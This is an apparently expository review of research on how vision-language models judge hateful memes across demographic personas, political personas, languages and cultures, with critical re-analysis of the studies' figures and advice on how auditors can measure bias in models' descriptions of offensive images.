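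The demographic information may not have caused this improvement. Only the prompt that included it specified which end of the 0-to-4 scale meant harmful, so the model may have just used the scale correctly more often. That would also explain why its scores improved by similar amounts for every group. Testing prompts that explain the scale but name no group, or name the wrong one, would show how much the demographic information contributed.

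### Demographic personas

*LLM-as-a-Demographic* (Occhipinti, Piergentili and Guerini, 2026), a text study with better controls, compared the answers of 23 open models with human ratings of offensiveness, politeness and intimacy. It found that giving a model a persona can make its answers less like those of the people the persona is meant to represent. Without a persona, the models' answers were generally closest to those of White, college-educated annotators.

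The researchers measured how far a model would have to shift its probabilities along the five-point rating scale to match a group's answers. This measure detects differences that an average can hide. In one example, four men and four women gave the same average offensiveness rating, but the men all chose ratings near the middle of the scale, while two of the women chose the lowest rating and one chose the highest.

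Telling instruction-tuned models to answer as a Black person moved their offensiveness ratings further from those of Black annotators. The change was equivalent to moving almost a third of the model's probability one step further from the annotators' answers. Black annotators rated the comments as more offensive than average by 0.052 on a scale from 0 to 1, but the persona raised the models' ratings by 0.080. Women's ratings were almost exactly average, yet a female persona raised the models' ratings by 0.039. The models seem to have applied a stereotype that these groups take offence easily. Personas did not worsen agreement with annotators in this way on politeness, so the result may not apply to every kind of judgement.

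Adding detail to a persona doesn't reliably bring a model's judgements closer to people's. In a test of sentiment in text, *Demographic Prompting at Scale* (2026) found that including all the demographic attributes at once substantially reduced agreement with people for every model. *Characterizing Age-Conditioned Affective Reasoning in Vision-Language Models* (2026) analysed 61,200 ratings of emotional images and found stereotyped answers when models took on the persona of an older adult. These results fit Kamruzzaman and Kim's finding that adding race and gender to a prompt rarely brought vision-language models closer to real raters.

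Demographic information can still help predict averages. Wang, Zhang and colleagues tested this in October 2026 with three text datasets, in *The Anatomy of Socio-Demographics in Pluralistic Offensiveness Modeling*. They compared prompts that left out the annotator's background, prompts that included it, and prompts that also asked the model to reason about how it might affect the annotator's view.

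For nine prompted models, the information made almost no difference to predictions about individuals. Balanced accuracy was 58.7 per cent without the information and 58.8 per cent with both the information and the extra reasoning. But when the researchers averaged the predictions for everyone who had rated a text, the mean squared error fell from 0.191 to 0.128. The error for demographic groups also fell, from 0.263 to 0.235.

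Averaging helps because it cancels out individual quirks and keeps any tendency the group shares. If the unexplained part of one person's answer has a variance of σ², that variance falls to σ²/n in the average for n people. No single characteristic, such as gender or race, explained more than 6.2 per cent of the variation in how people rated the same text. That is too little to predict one person's answer but can be enough to shift a group's average.

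Some of the improvement has little to do with knowing what each group thinks. Without demographic information, the models overestimated consensus. For 37 per cent of the texts, they predicted that fewer than 10 per cent of people would find the text offensive, but this was true of only 17 per cent of the texts. With demographic reasoning, the share of texts given such a prediction fell to 26 per cent. Mentioning a specific annotator may just lead a model to predict more disagreement, and stating in the prompt that people differ might achieve some of the same benefit.

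Wang and colleagues' figures also average across groups, so predictions could improve overall while getting worse for Black annotators, as happened in Occhipinti and colleagues' study. An auditor who uses a demographic persona needs real ratings from that group to check the persona's answers, which are otherwise only the model's unverified predictions of how the group would respond.

### Political personas and hateful memes

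Two studies from the University of Queensland tested whether giving a model a political persona changes how it judges memes. Both drew on 200,000 short, computer-generated descriptions of people. The researchers had each model respond to the 62 statements of the Political Compass Test as these personas. The test places a person on two scales, from economic left to right and from authoritarian to libertarian, and the researchers selected personas from the extremes.

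In *The Impact of Persona-based Political Perspectives on Hateful Content Detection*, Civelli, Bernardelle and Demartini (2025) had IDEFICS-3 judge 1,000 memes from the Hateful Memes dataset with each of 60 personas, 15 from each corner of the political compass. The personas' politics made almost no difference to the verdicts. Cohen's kappa averaged 0.863 between personas from the same corner and 0.851 between personas from different corners. When the researchers explicitly stated the politics of 20 left-wing and 20 right-wing personas, agreement between left and right was still 0.875.

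With the 60 personas, the model classified 90.8 per cent of the memes correctly and identified the target group for 87.6 per cent. These figures are suspiciously high, possibly because the model had seen the dataset's training memes before. *Ideology-Based LLMs for Content Moderation* (Civelli, Bernardelle and colleagues, 2025), a later study, left those memes out, and the same model's accuracy was only 61.2 per cent. Memorisation can't fully explain why politics mattered so little, though, because the earlier study found equally high agreement on test memes whose labels the researchers believed were not public.

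The later study used 458 memes, three vision-language models and 100 personas from each corner for each model. About 45 per cent of the memes were hateful. The table gives the share that each model flagged:

| Persona | Idefics3-8B | Qwen2.5-VL-7B | Qwen2.5-VL-32B |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Left, authoritarian | 11.2% | 3.0% | 48.1% |
| Left, libertarian | 12.9% | 4.5% | 53.2% |
| Right, authoritarian | 10.1% | 3.2% | 48.6% |
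| Right, libertarian | 11.8% | 5.6% | 45.1% |

With the largest model, the share of memes flagged was 8 percentage points higher for left-libertarian personas than for right-libertarian ones. The left-libertarian personas caught 76 per cent of the hateful memes, compared with 68 per cent for the right-libertarian personas. The published figures imply that they also wrongly flagged about 34 per cent of the harmless memes, compared with 26 per cent. Accuracy was almost the same, at 70.4 and 71.4 per cent respectively, because the extra hateful memes they caught were nearly offset by the extra harmless memes they flagged.

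Using any persona at all had the biggest effect. Qwen2.5-VL-7B's macro-F1 fell from 59.4 without a persona to 42.3 with one, and it detected fewer than one in ten hateful memes whatever the persona's politics. Its accuracy at identifying the target group fell from 59.7 to 56.2 per cent, while the other two models' accuracy fell by less than a point. A test of political personas therefore needs both a neutral persona and a prompt with no persona, to separate the effect of politics from the effect of playing a role.

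A persona's politics had a much larger effect when the content was political, but the researchers tested this only with text, using 688 hateful Reddit posts about political groups. Llama 3.1 70B flagged 61 per cent of the attacks on left-wingers with left-wing personas and 41 per cent with right-wing ones. For attacks on right-wingers, it flagged 63 per cent with left-wing personas and 76 per cent with right-wing ones. Hateful Memes mostly covers attacks based on race and religion, so the small differences in the meme tests don't rule out a similar bias on political memes. The studies also didn't compare the personas with real voters, so they can't show whether people on the left and right would disagree in the same way.

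### Whose judgement should a model reproduce?

Suppose 100 people judge a meme, and ten of them belong to the group it mentions. Eight of those ten call it hateful, as do 27 of the other 90. Overall, 35 per cent call the meme hateful, so the majority view is that it is harmless, although most of the group's members call it hateful.

The case for following the majority is that a platform's rules apply to everyone and should match what most users recognise as hate. A majority vote also gives everyone's judgement equal weight. But a small group will always be outvoted on an attack that outsiders don't recognise. Even if all ten members called this meme hateful, the total would be only 37 per cent. An attack can depend on a stereotype that some viewers don't know, as in the watermelon meme that GPT-4o judged harmless.

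Following the targeted group's judgements gives more weight to the people who are most likely to know such stereotypes and who suffer the harm. The main difficulty is that members of the group may not agree. The young Black raters in DIVE agreed only weakly, and the annotators who judged reclaimed uses of the n-word agreed no better than chance. A model that followed the group's majority would still go against the members who disagreed, including those whose own jokes or political arguments it removed.

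A model that reproduces the full spread of judgements would output 35 per cent, which keeps the disagreement visible. But a platform still has to remove the meme or leave it up. If the model used that percentage to pick a verdict at random, one user's post could be removed while another's identical post stayed up. A fixed threshold avoids that, but someone has to choose it, and a threshold of 50 per cent gives the same verdict as a majority vote.

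That objection is about how to make the decision, so there is still a good case for having the model estimate the spread of views first. The model could report both figures, 35 per cent overall and 80 per cent within the targeted group, and the platform could publish a rule for combining them. People could then dispute the choice of whose view counts, which would otherwise be hidden in the labels. The estimates aren't yet reliable enough to replace people, especially for minority groups, so a platform would still need members of those groups to judge a sample of the memes.

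An auditor can already score a model's verdicts against the majority label, the targeted group's label and the full spread of annotators' labels. If the model does worse on memes about one group by all three standards, the finding doesn't depend on whose judgement the auditor prefers. If it does worse only by the targeted group's label, it may be reproducing the judgements of a majority that overlooks attacks on that group.

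## Testing across languages and cultures

DIVE's raters lived in only two countries, and most of the memes discussed so far are in English. Researchers have tested models across more languages and cultures in two ways. Some ask people in several countries to label translations of the same memes, then check which country's labels the model matches best. Others collect memes that each community made for itself and score the model against local labels.

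In the first design the memes stay the same, so differences between the labels come from the annotators or the translation. This design can't show whether a model understands an Arabic or Bengali meme that nobody would have written in English. The second design tests this, but the memes, the annotators and the definition of hate all change along with the language, so a low score in one language could have several causes.

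### Three hundred memes in five countries

Bui, von der Wense and Lauscher (2024) used the first design in *Multi3Hate*. They took memes from an English-language website where users add captions to popular pictures, and chose 45 pictures on 15 topics, including Islam, Mexico, feminism and the police. They left out captions that a reader could judge without the picture, and captions with wordplay, which wouldn't translate. Native speakers then corrected machine translations into German, Spanish, Hindi and Mandarin. The dataset has 300 memes, each in five languages.

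The researchers recruited 445 annotators in the United States, Germany, Mexico, India and China, who judged the memes in their own language using the United Nations' definition of hate speech. At least five people labelled each version, and the majority decided its label. American annotators called 51 per cent of the memes hateful, Mexicans 55, Germans 59, Indians 60 and Chinese 63.

Any two countries gave a meme the same label 74 per cent of the time on average. The United States and Germany agreed most often, at 78 per cent, and the United States and India least often, at 67 per cent. All five countries agreed on only 44 per cent of the memes. One caption they disagreed on reads "just in time for new year in cologne". Only the German annotators called it hateful, probably because they remembered New Year's Eve 2015, when hundreds of people in Cologne reported sexual offences and a national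 argument about refugees followed.

Some of this disagreement comes from the choice of annotators rather than from culture. To measure how much, Bui and colleagues drew random panels of five annotators from all the countries combined. Two such panels disagreed about 21 per cent of the memes. Pairs of countries disagreed significantly more on average, so culture does matter. The United States and India, for example, disagreed about 33 per cent of the memes.

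The researchers also asked seven people with ties to both India and the United States why the two countries disagreed on particular memes. About 85 per cent of the explanations were cultural, such as different sensitivities about minorities or a stereotype that exists in only one country. That share is probably too high, because people who are asked why two countries disagree will usually find a reason, even if five different annotators would have agreed.

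The countries agreed least about memes on transgender people (61 per cent on average, and 42 per cent for the United States and China), but only three of the 45 pictures cover that topic. Starting from an English-language website also limited the range of topics. They include Christianity, Islam and Judaism but neither Hinduism nor caste, so the dataset can't test some of the hate that matters most in India.

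### Do models side with Americans?

Bui and colleagues tested five large models from 2024, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, with each language and with or without a typed copy of the caption. That made 50 combinations. With English prompts, the model's verdicts matched the American labels best in 42 of them, though in only 18 was the match significantly better than with the next country. These are GPT-4o's results when it received the typed caption:

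| Language of the memes | Match with US labels | Match with local labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
| German | 74.2% | 71.3% (Germany) |
| Spanish | 75.6% | 70.5% (Mexico) |
| Mandarin | 72.9% | 69.5% (China) |
| Hindi | 71.3% | 63.9% (India) |

A lenient model could agree most with the American labels without having an American outlook, because American annotators called the fewest memes hateful. A model that always answered "not hateful" would match 49 per cent of the American labels, 40 per cent of the Indian ones and 37 per cent of the Chinese ones. On the Hindi memes without typed captions, the open model InternVL2 scored 48.4 per cent against the American labels, 43.2 per cent against the Indian ones and 40.9 per cent against the Chinese ones. It was probably calling nearly every meme not hateful, but this result is still counted among the 42 that favour the United States.

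Leniency can't fully explain GPT-4o's results. On the English memes without typed captions, it matched 75.8 per cent of the American labels, 68.7 per cent of the Chinese ones and 63.1 per cent of the Indian ones. If leniency were the only cause, GPT-4o should have matched the Chinese labels least often, because Chinese annotators called the most memes hateful.

It is still unclear how far GPT-4o shares an American view. The published figures imply that it agreed with the Americans on about 70 per cent of the roughly 100 memes on which they and the Indians disagreed. But a model that always answered "not hateful" would have agreed with the Americans on about 64 per cent, because only the Indians called most of the disputed memes hateful. An auditor could test whether GPT-4o shares American norms or is simply lenient by scoring the two kinds of disputed meme separately. A lenient model would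 agree with the Americans only on the memes that the Indians alone called hateful, while a model with American norms would also agree with them on the memes that the Americans alone called hateful.

Bui and colleagues tried two simple ways to bring the models' judgements closer to those of local annotators, and neither worked. Writing the prompt in the local language made no significant difference to the match with local labels. A Hindi prompt raised Qwen2-VL's match with the Indian labels by 5.1 points, but it also raised the match with the German labels by 6.1, so the improvement was general. Naming the annotators' country in the prompt lowered GPT-4o's match with that country's labels by 1.4 to 2.8 points. Prompting with demographic personas has had similarly poor results.

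### Memes made in each language

Wang, Ren and colleagues (2026), in *From Native Memes to Global Moderation*, used the second design. They combined six existing datasets and kept each one's own labels:

| Language | Memes | Hateful | Labels |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Arabic | 3,061 | 13.0% | hateful or not |
| Bengali | 6,852 | 37.3% | hateful or not |
| English | 5,029 | 36.0% | hateful or not |
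| German | 179 | 58.1% | hateful or not |
| Italian | 1,000 | 50.0% | hateful or not |
| Spanish | 2,263 | 17.1% | hateful, inappropriate or neither |

A model's macro-F1 can differ between languages even without cultural bias, because it changes with the share of hateful memes in each dataset. A model that misses 30 per cent of hateful memes and wrongly flags 20 per cent of harmless ones in every language would score about 0.66 on the Arabic set and 0.74 on the German one. The Spanish scores are even less comparable, because the model has to choose between three labels and can lose points by calling a hateful meme merely inappropriate.

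The datasets also define hate differently. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their scores measure how well a model follows each dataset's local definition. The scores are useful to a platform that wants to apply that definition, but an auditor can't use them to determine whether the model would treat the same joke differently in another language.

The German memes may not be native, since the paper credits them to Multi3Hate, whose memes came from the English-language website. There are also very few. The published German error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT-4o mini fit a test of 19 memes, 11 hateful and 8 harmless, so a single changed verdict can move the score by several points.

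### The language of the prompt

Comparisons within one dataset avoid most of these problems, because the memes and labels stay the same while the prompt changes. Wang and colleagues gave each model its instructions either in English or in the language of the meme. The table shows average macro-F1 over the six languages, with no worked examples in the prompt:

| Model | English prompt | Native prompt | Change |
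| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.663 | 0.671 | +0.008 |
| GPT-4o mini | 0.621 | 0.553 | −0.068 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.557 | 0.549 | −0.008 |
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 0.522 | 0.492 | −0.030 |
| CogVLM2 (Chinese version) | 0.482 | 0.287 | −0.195 |
| CogVLM2 (English version) | 0.481 | 0.302 | −0.179 |
| InstructBLIP | 0.314 | 0.386 | +0.072 |

(The paper gives Llama's average with English prompts as 0.574, but its six published scores average 0.557.)

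Wang and colleagues conclude that native-language prompts significantly improve detection. Without worked examples, only one model in the table improved significantly: InstructBLIP, which did very badly with either prompt. Gemini's small gain comes entirely from German, where its score rose from 0.635 to 0.708 because it got one more meme right. Across the other languages, its average fell slightly with native-language prompts, from 0.669 to 0.664.

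GPT-4o mini's loss also comes mostly from one language, Arabic, where its score fell from 0.655 to 0.316. This accounts for more than four fifths of the drop in its average. With the Arabic prompt, it wrongly flagged 57 per cent of the harmless Arabic memes, up from 22 per cent. The researchers think this prompt made the model react to individual words, such as slang or aggressive vocabulary, even in harmless jokes. They suggest that its safety training works mainly in English.

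The size of that change is uncertain. Given the dataset's share of hateful memes, the published error rates for the Arabic prompt would give a macro-F1 of about 0.46, well above the published 0.316. For English memes, the "native" and English prompts are the same, yet the paper reports a false positive rate for GPT-4o mini of 45 per cent with one and 29 per cent with the other. Either the table contains a mistake or the model's answers vary a great deal between runs. The Arabic increase is about twice as large as this discrepancy, so the effect is probably real, but repeated runs are needed to confirm it.

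The average over six languages nearly hides this failure in Arabic, so an auditor should publish the results for each language separately.

### What translation changes

Some moderation systems translate a post into English before judging it. Wang and colleagues imitated this by translating each caption with Google Translate and giving the model the translation with the unchanged picture. They report that every model did best with the original caption, and that translation lowered the scores in all the languages.

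The main example is an Arabic meme about a couple's argument, in which someone reacts with exaggerated innocence to a partner's complaint. In colloquial Arabic, the complaint expresses harmless exasperation, much like telling someone that they have put you off dating. The literal English translation, "You made me hate girls," makes a complaint about one relationship look like hostility towards women. A model given only the translation flags the meme because the word "hate" appears next to a mention of a protected group.

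Translation can also hide hate. Wang and colleagues found that Bengali sarcasm often became a bland English statement, which a model would then approve. Since the mistakes go in both directions, a platform can't correct them just by making the model stricter or more lenient.

Lost meaning may not be the only cause of the lower scores. Two native speakers rated a sample of 50 translated captions for each pair of languages. On a four-point scale for preserving meaning, Spanish to English scored 2.89 and German to English scored 4. If lost meaning were the only cause, the German memes should have been unaffected. Another possible cause is that every picture still contained the original text, so the model received the caption in two languages at once. Rewording captions within the same language would show how much of the drop comes from any mismatch between the caption and the picture.

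Translating the text in memes seems to have helped in one study, or at least done no harm. Cao, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Offensive Memes with Social Biases in Singapore Context*, built a system that reads a meme's text, translates it into English, spells out local abbreviations and passes the result to a vision-language model with the picture. After training, LLaVA-NeXT scored 80.6 per cent with these extra steps and 72.6 per cent without them. Qwen2-VL scored about 80 per cent either way, probably because it could already read the text, while LLaVA-NeXT needed the transcript. The researchers didn't test the transcript without the translation, so the translation may have contributed little.

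Results from Bui and colleagues suggest that models often have trouble reading non-English text in images. When the researchers gave LLaVA OneVision the Mandarin captions as typed text, its agreement with the American labels rose from 55.7 to 65.3 per cent. Tests in other languages should therefore include at least one condition with a transcript in the original language.

### When a model writes the local labels

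A more basic problem with the Singapore scores is that the reference labels came from another model. Cao and colleagues collected about 112,000 memes, including 30,816 from Singaporean pages on Instagram, Facebook and Reddit. The Singaporean memes had no labels, so the researchers used GPT-4V to label them, following a definition of harmful memes from AI Singapore, a national research programme. They held back 2,897 of these memes as a test set. They had checked GPT-4V's labels by hand on 0.1 per cent of the images without human labels, which is at most 112 images.

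The best version of Qwen2-VL scored 80.6 per cent on this test, which measures how often a model agrees with GPT-4V. Many of the memes depend on local knowledge. In one, "YP" is Singaporean slang for young gangsters, usually Chinese, and the names of two shopping malls stand for the districts they are in. If GPT-4V didn't know the slang and labelled such a meme harmless, a model would score higher by making the same mistake than by understanding the meme.

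The true accuracy could be much higher or lower. Suppose GPT-4V agreed with Singaporeans on 80 per cent of the test memes. A model that agreed with GPT-4V on 80.6 per cent could then agree with Singaporeans on anything from about 61 to 99 per cent, depending on whether it disagreed with GPT-4V on memes that GPT-4V had labelled correctly or incorrectly. Cao and colleagues recognise the problem and recommend a test set labelled by human experts.

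Qwen2-VL may also have learned more about GPT-4V's labels than about Singapore. It scored 69.7 per cent before training and 79.2 per cent after training on the general memes alone. Adding the Singaporean memes and Wikipedia articles about the country raised this to just 80.4 per cent. The general memes may have taught it the definition and how GPT-4V tends to apply it, which would be enough to do well on a test that GPT-4V had labelled.

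Zeng, Guan and Matamoros-Fernández avoided this circularity by comparing models with human experts. They asked Gemini 1.5 and GPT-4o mini to judge Instagram images, including memes, that circulated among Chinese speakers and attacked people from mainland China. The models tended to call too much of the content hateful. They also hallucinated and lacked the linguistic and cultural sensitivity the task required.

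An audit organised by language can easily miss this kind of hate, because the attackers and their targets can both speak Chinese. Multi3Hate's Chinese labels all come from people whose home country is mainland China, so they can't show how Chinese speakers elsewhere would judge the same memes. The mistakes that Zeng and colleagues found are also evidence against the idea that models are generally too lenient outside English. Two studies can reach opposite conclusions about leniency if one uses mild jokes and the other uses content that borders on hate.

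### Overt and covert harm in English and Arabic

In *Harm or Humor*, Sharshar, Elgendy and colleagues (2026) tested newer models on hand-collected jokes, including 3,701 English and 2,304 Arabic images. Seven annotators labelled every joke. They also divided the harmful jokes into overt ones, with obvious signs such as swearing or graphic imagery, and covert ones, which require reasoning or cultural knowledge.

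The benchmark's definition of harm is much broader than hate speech. A joke could count as harmful if it had a sexual, violent or religious theme that might cause discomfort. One text example is a pun about a student who takes Viagra because his professor told him to study hard. A model that judged this joke harmless would be marked wrong, even though the joke isn't hateful.

The table shows the share of images each model flagged. The figures for harmless images are calculated from the paper's accuracy scores and the number of images of each kind, because the paper does not list them.

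| Model | English: overt | English: covert | English: harmless | Arabic: overt | Arabic: covert | Arabic: harmless |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-5.2 | 88.5% | 49.7% | 14% | 47.4% | 42.0% | 8% |
| GPT-4o | 80.5% | 45.1% | 12% | 46.8% | 42.0% | 4% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 81.2% | 33.7% | 8% | 68.7% | 41.9% | 3% |
| Gemini 3 Pro | 61.3% | 10.5% | 2% | 43.7% | 23.3% | 0.3% |
| Qwen2.5-VL-32B | 70.1% | 36.1% | 9% | 31.9% | 33.5% | 7% |
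| LLaVA-NeXT | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

In English, all the models that flagged anything caught far more overt harm than covert harm. In Arabic, they missed much more of the overt harm, and GPT-5.2 caught the two kinds at nearly the same rate. The models also flagged fewer harmless images in Arabic, so they missed more harm partly because they were less likely to flag any image. But that alone is unlikely to explain why GPT-5.2 missed more than half of the overt Arabic jokes.

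Sharshar and colleagues think that the models often failed to read or understand the Arabic text in the pictures. Their results for written jokes fit this explanation. GPT-5.2 caught 85.6 per cent of the overtly harmful Arabic jokes written as plain text, compared with 47.4 per cent of the images. However, the written jokes were different from those in the images, so they may have been easier. Running the images again with transcripts would be a better test.

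A single accuracy score for each language can hide how a model behaves. LLaVA-NeXT labelled every image harmless in both languages, yet its accuracy was 61.8 per cent in English and 33.5 per cent in Arabic. The difference comes entirely from the dataset, in which 38 per cent of the English images and 67 per cent of the Arabic ones are harmful.

Combining overt and covert harm would also be misleading. Gemini 2.5 Pro did worse in Arabic than in English on overtly harmful images, yet it caught about 42 per cent of all the harmful English images and 57 per cent of the Arabic ones. Overt images make up 56 per cent of the harmful Arabic images, against 18 per cent of the English ones.

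Gemini 3 Pro did worse than its predecessor on both kinds of harm in both languages. Sharshar and colleagues suggest that it treats dark jokes more permissively. They also blame its stricter filters, because they counted empty replies as harmful verdicts. The filters can't be much of the reason for its poor results on images, because counting a refusal as harmful lowers a model's score only when the image is harmless, and Gemini 3 Pro flagged very few harmless images in either language.

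## Analysing the words models use to describe offensive images

A system can correctly classify a meme as hateful even when its written interpretation misidentifies the group under attack. In *Demystifying Hateful Content*, Hee and Lee (2025) trained a classifier to judge each meme together with an interpretation written by mPLUG-Owl, an open vision-language model. One meme shows a crowd with rainbow flags and the question of when the reader last saw so many mentally ill people on a street, implying that LGBT people are mentally ill. mPLUG-Owl described the meme as a comment on mental illness in the community and warned against stigmatising people with mental disorders. The classifier still correctly labelled the meme hateful, but a moderator who relied on the interpretation would record the wrong group as the target.

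A description can also leave out what makes a meme hateful. One meme that Chowdhury and colleagues tested puts the words "family trip in Mexico" on a distressing picture of a border patrol agent with a group of people, probably migrants. Claude 3 Haiku described it as a family trip to Mexico. That wording is polite, but a blind user who relied on it would not know that the meme was cruel.

### Coding what a description contains

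To test a model's descriptions, an auditor needs memes whose targets people have already identified. The auditor asks the model an open question about each meme, such as what it is trying to convey, and collects perhaps ten answers. The question shouldn't mention hate or bias, since doing so may prompt the model to look for them. Two people who don't know the reference label then code whether each answer names the target, states the stereotype and identifies the meme as hostile.

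Coding the target and the hostility separately shows where a description fails. Qwen2, another model in Chowdhury and colleagues' test, identified the target by mentioning the border patrol agent and the likely immigrants, but found nothing offensive in the joke. Claude 3 Haiku missed both the target and the hostility. mPLUG-Owl recognised that the rainbow-flag meme was hostile but named the wrong target. Descriptions of harmless memes need coding too, because a model may report an attack that isn't there.

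The coders can check their work against HatReD, a dataset presented in *Decoding the Underlying Meaning of Multimodal Hateful Memes* (Hee, Chong and Lee, 2023). Four native English speakers wrote 3,304 reasons why 3,228 memes from the Hateful Memes data are hateful. Most reasons follow a template of a verb, a target and a claim, such as "dehumanises women as only good for washing dishes", so an auditor can score the target and the claim separately. But the dataset has 1,188 reasons about religion and only 231 about disability. The 328 about nationality cover 34 targets, or about ten each, which is too few to compare one nationality with another. Collecting more descriptions of the same memes wouldn't help much, because descriptions of the same meme aren't independent.

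### Comparing word frequencies

Coding shows whether a description is right, but a model could describe two groups correctly and still use harsher language about one of them. Fraser and Kiritchenko (2024), in *Examining Gender and Racial Bias in Large Vision-Language Models*, looked for such differences by counting words. They removed common words such as "the", reduced the rest to their dictionary forms and joined fixed phrases such as "parking lot". They then gave each word an association score for each group:

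score = log₂(word's share of the text about this group / word's share of the text about the other groups)

A score of 0 means the word is equally common in both sets of text, and a score of 1 means it is twice as common for this group. Fraser and Kiritchenko kept words that scored above 0.6, which means at least about 1.5 times as common. They discarded words that occurred fewer than three times and ranked the rest by frequency.

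In this invented example, a model has generated 10,000 words about memes showing group A and 12,000 about the same memes showing group B:

| Word | Uses for A | Uses for B | Score for A | Descriptions of A that contain it | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| aggressive | 24 | 12 | 1.26 | 21 | Kept for A |
| urban | 9 | 3 | 1.85 | 1 | Kept for A |
| joke | 30 | 33 | 0.13 | 28 | Below the threshold |
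| friendly | 10 | 24 | −1.00 | 9 | Kept for B |
| thug | 2 | 0 | Infinite | 2 | Too rare |

"Urban" has a higher score than "aggressive", but it's much weaker evidence because all nine uses come from one long answer. Counting how many descriptions contain a word, and how many different memes they cover, prevents one answer from dominating. The method also needs a minimum count, as "thug" shows, because any word that never occurs for the other group gets an infinite score, even if the model used it only once.

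The 0.6 threshold is not a test of statistical significance, so words can pass it by chance. Suppose the model treats both groups identically, each group has the same amount of text, and a word occurs four times, independently. There is a more than 60 per cent chance that one group will get at least three of the four uses, which is enough for the word to pass. To estimate how many words pass by chance, an auditor can randomly swap the group labels within each matched pair of memes, recalculate all the scores and repeat this many times.

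Memes cause two further problems. A model often quotes the text on the meme, so the auditor should exclude quotations or count them separately. A model may also use a derogatory word when criticising the meme. "The meme falsely portrays Muslims as terrorists" and "the meme shows a Muslim terrorist" both add to the count for "terrorist", though only the second repeats the stereotype as fact. Someone therefore has to read a sample of the sentences containing each word that passes.

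### The person in the orange jumpsuit

Fraser and Kiritchenko applied this method to parallel images, which show the same scene with a different person in it. They used Midjourney, an image generator, to make four versions of each of 50 everyday scenes, showing a Black man, a Black woman, a White man or a White woman. In ten scenes it was unclear whether crime was involved, including one of a person in an orange jumpsuit beside a chain-link fence.

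Four open models from 2023 were first asked to choose between an innocent and a criminal explanation for each of ten scenes, such as whether a person in a jumpsuit was a plumber or a prisoner. None of the models showed a significant difference in how often it chose the criminal explanation for Black and White people. Each model gave only 60 answers for each race, so this test could have missed a modest difference.

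The models then responded to six open prompts, three times for each picture. The prompts included describing the image, writing a story about it and speaking as the person shown. These are examples of the crime-related words in the resulting lists for the jumpsuit picture:

| Model | Black man | Black woman | White man | White woman |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| mPLUG-Owl | prisoner, inmate | imprisonment, parole | prison, criminal | none |
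| MiniGPT-4 | prison, convict | none | criminal | none |
| InstructBLIP | prisoner, criminal | prison, jail | none | none |
| LLaVA | detention, punishment | arrest | inmate, prisoner | sentence, suspicion |

Fraser and Kiritchenko conclude that all four models associated the Black man with crime and none associated the White woman with it. But LLaVA's words for the White woman include "innocence" and "prove", so at least one of its stories was probably about a woman accused of a crime. This makes the second claim less certain. As many models used crime words for the White man as for the Black woman, which suggests that gender mattered as well as race.

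Some of the words probably come from very few answers. LLaVA's lists include "Olivia", "Jasmine" and "Dwayne", presumably the names of characters in its stories. If a name can make the list because one story repeats it, "prisoner" could too. Each group also had only one picture of the scene, and the researchers acknowledge that the four versions differ in small details.

The other scenes gave mixed results, and five of the ten showed no obvious difference. In a courtroom picture, words such as "defendant" appeared only in descriptions of Black people. MiniGPT-4 described only the White man in a ski mask as a criminal. When the person was Black, mPLUG-Owl mentioned a nonexistent gun in two scenes. This is the most convincing finding because anyone can check it against the picture, whereas people may disagree about whether "urban" is an insult.

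An unbiased description is hard to define. In stories LLaVA generated, a Black male runner grew up in a low-income neighbourhood, while a White female runner had two successful parents and went to a private school. Fraser and Kiritchenko regard such stories as stereotypes, but also point out that ignoring race completely can mean ignoring discrimination. An explanation of a hateful meme has to name the group under attack, so an auditor should expect group names to differ and look for differences in the other words.

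### Few word counts for offensive images

The pictures in that study were ambiguous, not hateful. Huang, Qin and colleagues (2025) report a much larger count in *VISBIAS*, using ordinary photographs. They collected 700 pictures of people in seven occupations, ten for each combination of occupation, gender and race. They then had several models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Pro, describe every picture 16 times, for 11,200 descriptions per model. The word "Muslim" appeared only in descriptions of Middle Eastern people, and the models mentioned race much less often for White people than for Black or Asian people.

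Many of the other words reflect what was in the photographs. GPT-4o's distinctive words for Black people include "burger", "truck" and "apron", and Gemini's include "Embiid", the surname of a basketball player. These words probably describe the pictures accurately, but the pictures differed between groups. Having 16 descriptions of each photograph makes the word counts look more precise but does not remove this problem, most of which can be avoided by using parallel images.

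There is very little evidence on whether chat models use harsher words about an offensive image when the target is Black, Jewish or female. Neither study can show whether they do, and the main studies of hateful memes rate explanations instead of comparing vocabulary by group. The FBHM benchmark would be a good starting point because it has ten versions of each meme, each with a different target. An auditor could collect descriptions of every version, remove the names of the groups and compare the remaining words.

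There is slightly more evidence on whether models' wording varies by topic. *Multimodal Understanding of Memes with Fair Explanations* (Zhong and Baghel, 2024) used Google's Perspective service to score meme explanations for toxicity. When LLaVA was given only the picture, Perspective flagged 28 of its 1,518 explanations of memes from a political board on 4chan, an anonymous forum, and 1 of its 559 explanations of memes from a general collection that excluded offensive ones. The political memes contain more offensive text for LLaVA to quote, so the difference doesn't show that it describes politics with more hostility.

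### How well models explain hateful memes

*From Meme to Threat* (Ma, Shen and colleagues, 2025) reports the most favourable results. The researchers collected 12,775 responses from seven open models to 39 hateful memes and checked by hand how informative and sound the responses were. The models could identify what was in the pictures and interpret the cultural and emotional background, especially for well-known memes. But the same models could also generate new hateful text from the memes.

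The study has about 330 responses per meme, enough for a detailed picture of each one, but 39 memes are too few to compare many target groups. Models may also do better on famous memes because they have learned the long explanations published on websites, and they may do much worse on new memes.

Hee and Lee's results are less encouraging. Three university students rated interpretations of 150 hateful memes, 50 each from Hateful Memes, HarMeme and MAMI, on a scale from 1 to 5. The interpretations came from the kind of open model available in 2023:

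| What the students rated | Average score | Interpretations that averaged 3 or less |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clarity | 3.78 | 38 of 150 |
| Cultural relevance | 3.38 | 63 of 150 |
| Recognition of hateful elements | 3.23 | 67 of 150 |
| Accuracy | 3.21 | 66 of 150 |
| Helpfulness | 3.15 | 71 of 150 |

(The paper puts all the remaining interpretations at 4 or higher, but its median accuracy score is only 3.33, so the label should probably read "above 3".)

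The models' interpretations scored higher for clarity than for accuracy, so they could mislead a moderator in a hurry. Hee and Lee found three recurring faults: models misidentified things in the picture, took sarcasm or wordplay literally, or left the interpretation unfinished. The scores may overstate how well the models do, because the prompt told the models to look for prejudice and included the meme's text.

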